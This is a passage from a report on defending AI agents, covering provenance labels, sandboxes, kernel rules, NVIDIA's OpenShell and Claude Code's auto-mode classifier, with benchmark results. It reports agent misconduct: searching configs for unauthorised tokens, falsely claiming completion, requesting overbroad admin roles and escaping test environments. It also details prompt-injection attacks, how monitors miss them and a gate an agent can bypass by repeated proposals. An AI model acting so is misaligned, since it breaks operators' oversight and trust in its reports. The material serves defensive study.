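Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, then planted attacks in the data. With the policy checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. AgentDojo scored a few of these as successes, but the researchers reviewed them by hand and concluded that the attacks had been blocked, had broken no policy or had only altered text.

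The checks therefore provided the security, and hiding the data mainly reduced what they cost in completed tasks:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four types, the checks cut the ordinary agent's success from 84% to 42%, and FIDES reached 50%. Travel is the exception because the policies let many travel tools run on untrusted data, so the checks did not lower the ordinary agent's success there, and because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16.

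The perfect security score depends on every data field being labeled correctly. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. An organization deploying an agent has no such list of attacks and would have to work out for itself which fields outsiders can write to.

Reports of CaMeL's task success vary widely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, say that it completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks in its original tests. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a rerun of CaMeL's published code in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw and Progent each completed 59. The rerun needed an adapter to connect CaMeL to the test, which may have caused some of the failures. But Garby and colleagues also found that turning on CaMeL's policies halved its success rate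 on the banking tasks. Their own agent, with enforcement always on, roughly matched the success rate of CaMeL without its policies and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

Kolluri and colleagues, from the same Microsoft group as FIDES, think such comparisons are unfair to the defences. An ordinary agent gets its high score by being allowed to do anything, whereas careful operators make it ask a person before each action with consequences. They therefore counted the tasks that an agent finished without needing any approval. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks this way, the same agent with labels 35.5%, and FIDES 50.1%. Prudentia, a successor to FIDES that gives the planning model information about the labels and policies, finished 59.1%. These results are a strong argument for using labels if operators would otherwise approve every action by hand,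 but a weaker one if they let agents run unattended and would mainly notice the lost tasks.

All these models are old by late 2026. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 suggests that current models would handle the variables better and fail fewer tasks. A better model would not help when the policy forbids an action the task requires.

### When the plan depends on the data

In many tasks, the right actions depend on data the agent has to read first. Costa and colleagues found that this was true of 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. Many of FIDES's failures in banking came from requests to read a file and carry out its instructions. The checks blocked the resulting payments, as the designers intended. The shop's support desk would have the same difficulty, since a ticket may call for a refund, a replacement or only an apology.

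One reply is to write the alternatives into the plan beforehand. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried this with agents that operate a computer through its screen, where almost every step depends on what has just appeared. Their planning model never sees the screen, so it writes branches for whatever might appear. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with four in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the method kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker who controls part of the screen can also influence which branch the agent takes, and policies help little because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. The approach suits a support desk better, because most tickets fall into a few types, and refunds and emails are named actions that a policy can check.

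Another option is to have a person vouch for the text. In Kolluri and colleagues' example, an email contains a harmless to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential tool call. If the agent reads the email without an endorsement, a person must approve all ten calls. If the person first endorses the email as trusted, the agent can complete them without asking again. This requires fewer approvals but adds risk, because one careless endorsement exposes the agent to everything in the text. The tests assumed that people always judge correctly, although the researchers acknowledge that people who face frequent requests start approving them without much thought.

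### When labels spread

Under strict rules, a label can only become stricter as the agent reads more, so by the end of a long run the agent tends to be allowed to do very little. Researchers call this label creep. In the order list example, a single lookup was enough to leave the agent unable to answer the customer.

Operators can slow the spread of labels by dividing the work among agents. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated teams of agents on thousands of randomly generated tasks, without using a language model. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after an agent had been exposed to it. The share fell when they spread a task over more agents, and fell further when they gave the sensitive tools to only a few of them. Direct links between agents also helped, because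 a coordinator that relays every message picks up every label. The shop could have one agent handle the order list and another answer tickets.

When agents link directly to each other, the number of channels to monitor can grow roughly with the square of the number of agents. Even the best arrangement left some calls under the sensitive label, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that operators also need safe ways to lower labels. They counted labelled calls rather than failed tasks, so their results do not show how much useful work a real team would lose.

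*APPA* (2026) lets operators register trusted transformations and declare in advance what label the output will carry. The shop might register a function that counts the day's orders and declare that anyone may read the total. If the declared label is too permissive, the engine can allow a call it should have refused.

*Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs actually flowed into a call and drops the labels of the rest. With a small open model as the agent, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. None of these misses let an attack past the trust policy in the test. But because the labels now depend on a statistical estimate, the engine can apply its policy perfectly and still allow a leak. A shop might accept that risk for delivery notes and keep the strict rule for its customer list.

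## Limiting what the agent can reach

Fixed rules and provenance labels still let the agent propose a harmful call, which other software then has to recognise. Some engineers prefer to remove the access such a call would need. If the shop's support agent has no tool, file or password that leads to the full order list, no ticket can make it email the list to a stranger, even if nobody foresaw the attempt. Security engineers call this principle least privilege, meaning that a program gets only the access its job requires.

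Most agents start with far more access than they need. Help Net Security's *Hazmat* (2026) explains that a coding agent launched in the usual way runs under its user's account and can read whatever the user can, including login keys and cloud credentials. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned about such broad access, and about how hard it is to spot unexpected behaviour when agents act quickly.

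### Sandboxes and file limits

A sandbox restricts what a program can reach. The stricter ones rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs have to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network, so the kernel's limits also cover any programs the agent starts. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) describes an open-source sandbox that uses kernel features to remove access from a running program until it exits.

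Hazmat, another open-source tool, gives the agent a separate account on the user's machine and shares only the project folder with it. In a demonstration, a command inside the sandbox can write a file to the project but can't read a private key from the user's home folder. Hazmat's developers call the design verified because a computer can check its formal specification, but the installed program can still contain bugs.

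Limits that are too tight stop the agent from working. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, the company's coding agent has no network access by default, but it can change files in its project folder, except for some protected settings. It can also read most of the files its user can, because compilers and similar tools need files from all over the machine. Some of those files may contain passwords, but the agent can't upload them directly without network access.

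A sandbox doesn't check whether the agent's work inside the boundary is harmful. OpenAI warns that if an agent plants malicious code in a file it is allowed to edit, the user's own software might later run that code outside the sandbox. Strands Box, an AWS sandbox, adds rules about how the agent uses its access. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) reports that the agent's commands, code, tool calls and network traffic go through four checkpoints that share one event history. The design requires operators to trust more code. Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that this creates more room for bugs, and that a bug could let an action bypass the policy.

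Operators also need to know that the sandbox is running. GitLab says that by default its coding agents will run without their sandbox if the machine does not support it, with only a warning in the log. Since version 19.6, administrators have been able to make such runs fail instead. For comparing products, TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the head of the software vendor Coder, recommends a taxonomy that scores the strength of each limit from 0 to 4. A limit scores 1 if the agent's program can ignore it, and 3 if it is a kernel limit that nobody can lift once it applies.

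### Outbound connections and credentials

An agent that has read secret data still needs a way to send it out, so operators can block all outbound connections by default and allow only those a task needs. The support agent needs the ticket, order, payment and mail services. GitLab points out that every allowed service extends the agent's reach, because an agent that takes over a service can use that service's connections too. Even without taking over the shop's mail service, the agent can email data to anyone if the service accepts any recipient, and it never has to contact an unapproved server.

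The agent also needs credentials to use these services. In credential brokering, other software holds the real keys and uses them on the agent's behalf. Nono does this in three steps:

1. The agent receives a placeholder, which no outside service accepts, and puts it in its request.
2. A proxy outside the sandbox receives the request and fetches the real key from secure storage.
3. The proxy inserts the key into the request only if it is going to the approved service.

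The agent never sees the key, so it cannot leak the key or save it for later. It can still do anything the key permits, as long as the proxy forwards its requests. If the shop's payment key can issue refunds of any size, brokering alone will not stop a $5,000 refund.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage if a key leaks. HashiCorp Vault, a system for storing secrets, can issue them. Nono similarly gives each tool call access only to the files and network addresses it needs, and only until the call ends.

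### Test systems, spending caps and stop switches

If coding agents test their changes in a system with its own database and credentials, a mistaken deletion there cannot destroy customer records. But full separation makes the tests less realistic. Abnormal AI's *Make Every PR Prove Itself* describes how the security company gives each coding agent its own near-production environment, so that reviewers of more than 200 changes a day can see the code working against live services. These environments contain real data and cloud credentials. A separate copy of the database protects the original from bad writes, but the customer details in the copy are just as confidential, and the credentials may give the agent access to other systems.

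A spending cap limits the total loss without checking whether each payment is correct. Brooker gives the example of a payment service capped at $100 a day. The shop's limit of $100 per order does not limit the total, since an agent that wrongly refunded $100 on each of 300 orders would pay out $30,000 without exceeding it. A cap of $2,000 a day would stop the agent after 20 of those refunds. If the payment provider enforces the cap, it still works when the shop's own gateway fails. On a busy day, the cap will also delay refunds that customers are owed.

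The same kind of cap can apply to messages. AWS demonstrates Strands Box with an agent that can post to a chat channel at most three times in ten minutes. A fourth post within that time fails with an error message that includes the rule, so the agent can work out that it should wait.

A stop switch has to revoke access, because the agent may ignore an instruction to stop. With brokered credentials, the operator can cut off the supply of keys at the proxy, close the agent's network connections, and then end its process. If the agent instead holds a real key that is valid for an hour and the service cannot cancel it early, the key may keep working until it expires. The switch also works only if a person or monitoring software notices the problem in time.

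For the shop's support agent, the limits might look like this:

| Limit | The shop's setting | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | One empty working folder, no staff files | Misuse the tools it has |
| Network | Ticket, order, payment and mail services only | Email any address the mail service accepts |
| Credentials | Proxy holds the keys; order lookup covers only the order on the open ticket | Misread that order |
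| Test system | New versions run first on invented customers | Behave differently with real ones |
| Spending cap | $2,000 in refunds a day | Pay wrong refunds up to that total |
| Stop switch | Any shift manager can revoke every key | Complete calls already in progress |

The narrow order lookup does the most to prevent the leak of the order list, because the agent cannot fetch the list at all. None of these limits stops the $105 refund, because issuing refunds is part of the agent's job. The shop still needs the rule that sends larger refunds to a person.

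### ActPlane: rules in the operating system

Kernel limits usually restrict what a program can reach, but many working rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, software teams often tell coding agents to run the tests before they commit a change (save it to the project's permanent history). *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces such rules in the Linux kernel. The system can therefore catch a commit made inside a script, which a check on tool calls may miss.

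In ActPlane's language, the rule might read:

```
rule tested-commits-only:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0
  since write "src/**"
  because "Run npm test first."
```

The rule stops the agent from committing unless the test command has succeeded (exit code 0) since the last change to a file in the source folder. Without the `since` line, the agent could run the tests once, edit the code afterwards and commit the changes untested.

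ActPlane enforces the rule in five steps:

1. A compiler translates the rule into a compact table of events and conditions. The explanation after `because` stays outside the kernel.
2. ActPlane loads the table into a checking program inside the kernel, using a Linux feature called eBPF.
3. The checking program labels the agent's process and passes the label on to programs it starts and files it writes. It stores each set of labels as 64 bits, so it can combine two sets in a single operation.
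4. When the tests end, it records whether they passed. A later change to the source files makes that result out of date.
5. When a commit starts, it looks up the record and ends the process if no current pass exists. The harness then gives the model the explanation.

A rule can end a process after the forbidden operation has begun (`kill`), refuse the operation before it begins (`block`), or only send the agent a message (`notify`). An operator who wants to protect data from deletion should use `block`, since `kill` may act too late.

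Both operators and agents can write rules. Zheng and colleagues studied instruction files from 64 popular software projects and found that about 74% of the policies that software could observe depended on details of the project or task, such as which command runs the tests. An agent that has read the project can use these details to write rules. ActPlane lets it add rules for itself and any agents it starts, but the kernel rejects any that would weaken a rule already in force.

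Only rules loaded before the agent starts provide a safety guarantee. A compromised agent could write useless rules for itself, so Zheng and colleagues treat self-written rules as help for an agent that is trying to comply. A model may write the preloaded rules, provided it finishes before the agent starts and the agent cannot change them.

### What the ActPlane tests measured

The main test covered 38 rules from real projects. For each rule, it used two recorded runs that obeyed the rule and three that broke it. A model translated the rules into ActPlane's language. An agent then continued each run, and another model judged whether the run ended in compliance without any wrongful interference.

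| System | Correct outcomes in 190 runs |
|---|---|
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 45.3% |
| A model that reviews each tool call | 48.4% |
| FIDES | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 75.8% |

The explanations accounted for much of the improvement. With them, the agent complied after 97.7% of the violations that ActPlane detected, compared with 31.4% when it received only a refusal. However, the judge counted 18 of the 76 obedient runs as wrongly blocked with explanations, compared with one run without them.

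ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. The kernel applied the translated rules consistently, but some were too narrow. After the model revised the rules once, based on the missed cases, detection rose to 94.7%. That figure comes from the same runs used for the revision, so detection on new runs would probably be lower.

Another test used 361 workplace tasks that can lead an agent into unsafe actions. A model wrote the rules beforehand, using only the task description. Without ActPlane, 106 tasks ended unsafely, and ActPlane prevented 78 of these outcomes, or 74%. The other 28 involved harmful messages, harmful file contents or changes inside a remote service, none of which its kernel checks could detect. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had ended safely without it, so an operator would have to handle a fair number of false alarms.

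The checks slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded. Compiling the Linux kernel, a much heavier job, slowed by less than 8.4% even with 100 rules. Agents spend much of their time waiting for the model, so most operators would hardly notice the delay.

### NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform

NVIDIA announced its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026, after several AI laboratories reported that agents had broken out of test environments. NVIDIA (2026) argues that agents need security controls independent of the model, much as browsers isolate web pages without trusting their authors. The platform combines OpenShell, open-source software that runs agents in sandboxes, with Sentry, a design for monitoring them from separate hardware.

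NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes four components:

- The sandbox contains the agent and uses kernel controls to limit its files and network access. The same limits apply to programs the agent starts.
- The supervisor, one for each sandbox, checks outbound requests against policy. It can let the agent read through a service while refusing writes through the same service, and it keeps the real credentials away from the agent.
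- The gateway manages many sandboxes and their policies. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* calls it the control plane.
- The policy prover uses formal logic to check whether a policy stays within boundaries set by the operator. It either proves that the policy does or gives an example of an action that would exceed them.

OpenShell refuses access by default, and an agent that needs more access can request it. Salesforce has connected this process to Slack, so staff can approve or reject requests in the chat program they already use.

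Sentry runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a machine's network traffic. Ordinary security software runs on the same machine as the programs it monitors, so an attacker who takes over the machine may be able to switch the software off. NVIDIA says controls on BlueField keep working even after such a takeover. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin POD systems, BlueField-4 sits on the machine's only path to the model. An agent needs the model to choose each step, so closing that path stops the agent from planning further. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds.

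Sentry is optional and requires supported hardware. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* notes that operators can deploy the parts of the platform they need, so a company without BlueField-4 can still use OpenShell. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes Sentry as a safety net, not a universal off switch.

Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* points out that NVIDIA would supply both the machines and the system that monitors them, and considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted behaviour. That depends partly on which method Sentry uses. It acts as a deterministic control when it compares a request with a fixed policy, but it can also look for unusual behaviour with specialised AI models, which are learned guards and make some errors.

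### NVIDIA's 416-decision test

NVIDIA tested OpenShell by having agents try to gain write access to a protected code repository. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions. According to Blanco (2026), in *NVIDIA OpenShell pone límites reales a los agentes de IA*, the attacking agents ran with reduced safeguards and tried to persuade an AI reviewer to grant their requests. The reviewer made 416 decisions and mistakenly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

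The result supports using a fixed check behind an AI reviewer, because the reviewer's mistake had no effect. But the proposal the reviewer approved was malformed, so the rejection may show only that OpenShell catches malformed policies. A well-formed policy that granted the same access would have been a harder test.

The test was also small. Even if attackers succeeded in 22% of sessions on average, twelve independent sessions would all pass without a breach about 5% of the time. NVIDIA designed and ran the test on its own product, and no independent test seems to have been published. Biometric Update reports that more than 100 organisations are working with the platform's technologies, but this does not show that the controls hold under attack.

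### Do useful agents need broad access?

The main objection to these limits is that they make agents much less useful. An engineer who asks an agent to find out why a website has slowed down cannot list beforehand every log, database and setting the agent will need. Similarly, OpenAI allowed Codex to read widely because stricter limits would have broken many ordinary tasks.

Supporters of least privilege reply that operators can grant access one task at a time. An agent may need many systems over a month but only a few at any moment. The Indian Express's *Amid calls for 'pacing,' a new Nvidia safety tool* (2026) describes an agent that can fetch an invoice from one folder but cannot open unrelated systems or change other files. The shop could similarly give its support agent access to a single order record when the agent starts on a ticket and remove that access when the ticket is resolved.

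Per-task access can also cover work that nobody planned in detail. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) describes Rex, a tool for scripts that an agent writes as it works. Rex checks every file, network and process operation in a script against a Cedar policy before allowing it. An agent investigating a slow website could write any script, but the script could read only the logs and restart only the services that the policy permits. Any other operation would return an error, and the agent could then ask for more access.

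A person or an AI reviewer then has to decide on each request, and either can approve one by mistake. Operators can reduce the risk by setting an outer boundary beforehand and letting the reviewer grant access only within it. OpenShell's policy prover is designed for this. The shop, for example, might let a reviewer give the support agent access to any single order but never to the whole list. This works well when operators can say in advance what an agent should never touch. It helps less when the task itself requires dangerous access, as it would if the engineer wanted the agent to repair the slow database as well as diagnose it.

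## Leaving decisions to judgement

Whether a command is correct sometimes depends on what the user meant, and the command itself doesn't show that. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user told a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. That command would have been correct if the user meant the shared branches, but they may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

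Provenance labels don't help here, because the request came from the user and no third-party text was involved. Limiting access doesn't help much either, since an agent that maintains a repository may need to delete branches. A rule could forbid deleting shared branches, but it would also block users who want them deleted. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) argues that rule writers cannot anticipate every context, so fixed rules will block some legitimate actions and allow some harmful ones.

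If the right answer depends on what the user meant, the agent, a second model or a person has to interpret the request.

### The agent's own judgement

GitHub Next's *Agency is the New Resilience* defends the variation between agent runs, which most engineers treat as a problem. It argues that agents change their steps because their surroundings change, and that they usually reach the same goal by different routes. If a service changes its interface and rejects a request, an agent can use the error message to rewrite the request. If a file has moved, the agent can search for it. If a response counts as an error but contains what the agent needed, the agent can use it and carry on. An ordinary script would stop in each case unless a programmer had prepared for it.

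The same resourcefulness can cause harm. In another example from Anthropic's log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. It was looking for another way to finish its task, much as it would look for a missing file, but nobody had authorised it to use those tokens. GitHub Next says agents should adapt "within the boundaries and guardrails" people set, so its argument is compatible with controls.

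Better training can make an agent's choices safer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. With no permission checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 19.03% without checks and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. In this test, the choice of model made more difference than the automatic reviewer. However, Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against an older Claude model, so the results don't show how well the newer models would resist attacks designed for them.

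*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with accidental harm as well as attacks. They used 682 coding tasks in which the obvious way to do the job causes damage, such as leaking a password. With no approval step, DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 52.7% of tasks and GLM-5.3-Flash in 19.7%. The best existing guard they tested reduced GLM-5.3-Flash's rate only to 14.8%. An operator using DeepSeek-V3.2 would probably gain more from changing the model than from adding one of these guards.

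Agents are less dependable when they judge their own work. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), OpenAI's Codex CLI wrote and passed its own tests in all 36 steps of one experiment. In 11 of those steps, it reported the task complete although its work failed more than half of the hidden tests. Claude Code made no such false claim in the 18 steps where it reported completion. An agent that wrongly judges its work complete may go on to publish it or delete the backup.

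### A second model as judge

A learned guard can examine an agent's inputs, its outputs, or a proposed action and its context. Díaz and colleagues describe small classifiers that check inputs and outputs for signs of attack, and models that predict whether a plan will end badly. A "guardian agent" is a broader tool. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Meghan Hollis of the research firm Gartner describes it as software that monitors agents and their interactions with tools, data and people, using both AI and deterministic checks.

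Classifiers can fail badly on material unlike their training data. The system in *Parallax* (2026) includes a detector trained on the text of prompt injections. In the strictest setting, which applied the detector to every type of action, the system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The detector caused 14 of these errors, labelling ordinary file changes, emails and web requests as attacks with complete confidence. The system blocked none of the 50 when it skipped the detector for the types of action that the detector often misclassified.

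Even a suitable classifier has to trade one kind of error for another. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares two models that decide which permissions an agent needs for a task. RoBERTa-large, a small model trained for the job, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku did so in only 11%, but it granted more unnecessary permissions.

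### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code used to ask its user before running commands or changing files. Auto mode gives most of these decisions to a classifier. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November, except in a configuration used with health data.

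Anthropic describes how auto mode handles a proposed action:

1. Fixed rules allow tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and actions covered by the user's own narrow permissions. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as one for every Python command, because they would let the riskiest actions skip the classifier.
2. Fixed rules also allow edits inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes later.
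3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. It first gives a yes-or-no answer without any reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If that answer is to block, the same model looks at the action again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.
5. If the classifier refuses, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode returns control to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

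The classifier's instructions contain more than 20 rules about what to block, a list of exceptions and a description of the systems the user trusts. They also require it to check whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action serves the user's goal. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion.

Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. An agent might argue persuasively for a bad action, and a result might contain an attacker's instructions. Leaving both out also improved the classifier's performance on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had asked. But if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. A separate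 detector scans tool results for injected instructions and warns the agent when it finds any.

### What auto mode misses

Anthropic measured the classifier on ordinary tool calls by its staff, on real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and on artificial attempts to leak data:

| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
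| Unauthorised actions missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial leaks missed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% represents about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The reason for using a model here is to judge consent, but in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger and wrongly classified the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) had not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

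Anthropic has since given the classifier more facts, such as whether an upload would go to a public repository and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic says these and other changes reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7% on artificial attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Part of that test used attacks Anthropic had never seen.

Vague requests produced much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test by Ji and colleagues, who varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 harmful actions (81%) and blocked 19.8% of harmless ones. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier, because the fixed rules in the first two steps had already allowed them. Ji and colleagues made the requests ambiguous on purpose,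 so the miss rate in ordinary work is probably much lower. But people also give agents vague instructions in practice, and Anthropic's 52 examples came from real sessions.

A classifier also can't assess information it isn't given. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command that deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, and in one of their examples it also erases the source code. They built 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way, each paired with a harmless version that used the same request and command. Auto mode, running with other companies' models in place of Anthropic's, let 62.7% of the dangerous tasks end in harm.

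Their own system, Caper, runs the command in a disposable copy of the workspace, as Tether does, but gives a model a report of the effects instead of checking them against a fixed policy. Harm fell to 7.8%, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the twins and still let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks cause harm. The report therefore reduced both kinds of error, which a stricter threshold can't do. The tests did not include attackers who knew about Caper. Caper runs commands with the network switched off because rolling back the copy cannot recall data that has already left the machine.

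### A decision gate built from a written policy

Auto mode's classifier makes one overall decision about each action. JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), breaks the decision into small questions and leaves anything that can be calculated to code. Before the system goes into use, a language model turns the organisation's policy into yes-or-no questions, a logical rule that combines the answers, and ordinary code that checks the records. When the agent proposes a change, the gate works like this:

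```
violations = problems the code finds in the call and records

for each question about the conversation:
    answer "no" if P(yes) is 0.05 or less
    otherwise answer "yes"

if there are violations, or the rule is false for these answers:
    return the call to the agent with the reasons
otherwise:
    run the call
```

`P(yes)` comes from Kev, a "decision model" that gives a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. In an airline's cancellation policy, the code calculates the hours since booking, and Kev judges whether the customer asked to cancel or only asked about cancelling. The estimated cost of the checks was less than a fifth of a cent per task with Kev, compared with one to two cents with commercial language models.

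The gate returns a call at most twice. If the agent then proposes another, that call runs unchecked, so an agent can get past the gate by continuing to propose calls. JevAct is therefore suitable for improving an agent's accuracy, but not as the only protection for a payment system.

A test of the parts, using GPT-4.1 on 50 airline tasks, shows how much of the benefit came from fixed code:

| Gate | Tasks completed correctly |
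|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Every change returned once, without checking it | 50.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code checks only | 68.0% |
| Both | 72.0% |

The last two results differ by only two tasks in a single trial, so Kev may have added little to the code checks. Another agent, gpt-oss-120b, improved just as much when the gate returned calls at random as when it checked them.

On telephone support tasks, a related check stopped agents from giving up too early. All eight agents improved, and the share of tasks they solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. The gain disappeared when the researchers used a different model to play the customer, so it may not carry over to real customers.

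The gate also missed many errors. In a set of 260 proposed airline changes, Kev flagged 32 of the 101 wrong ones and only two of the 159 correct ones. Forty-two of the wrong changes passed every question because the questions came from the airline's policy, not the customer's request. A judge that answers only questions about policy can miss the user's intent, just as a fixed rule can.

### When harmful actions are rare

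A guard can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are harmful. A guard catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

```
harmful actions caught = 10 × 0.90     = 9
harmful actions missed = 10 − 9        = 1
false alarms           = 9,990 × 0.01  ≈ 100
all alarms             = 9 + 100       = 109
```

Only nine of the 109 alarms, about 8%, are real, which is why Anthropic accepts more misses in return for fewer false alarms. The first stage, with a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, would produce about 850 false alarms over the same 10,000 actions, while the full system, with a rate of 0.4%, would produce about 40.

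The harm a false alarm does depends on who has to deal with it. In auto mode, the agent usually tries another approach. If every alarm went to a person, that person would see about eleven false ones for each real one and would soon expect the next one to be false too.

### Human approval

People approve nearly every action that agents ask permission to take. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, then put the figure at 97% in August 2026. Most of the commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to pay more attention when there are fewer decisions and each one matters more.

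Anthropic had a research company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline fits with fatigue, but even the fresh testers approved more than four in five of the dangerous commands. They also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

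Anthropic's data from real use are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each call himself. If many users do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious harm because the work is riskier.

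*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects, which left the user too little information to judge it. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described giving up on reviewing prompts because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. A tool that treats a long run of approvals as a sign of trust may therefore give the agent more freedom because the user has stopped reading the prompts.

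Human review worked better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who decided case by case approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw in prompts. Participants who wrote their own permission policies beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than this group. That supports the argument that people can't foresee everything they will want to forbid, although only 16 participants wrote policies.

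Companies can reserve people's attention for the decisions that need it most. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. Anthropic chose which customers to feature, so these accounts show how the arrangement can work but not how often it fails.

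### Using rules and judgement together

Learned guards become less reliable when an opponent studies them and adapts. Their defenders reply that these guards catch dangerous actions that no rule writer foresaw. Anthropic gives an example from its own offices, where somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked it because the role went far beyond the request. A fixed rule could ban that role only if somebody had thought to write it, and it would also stop people who needed the role.

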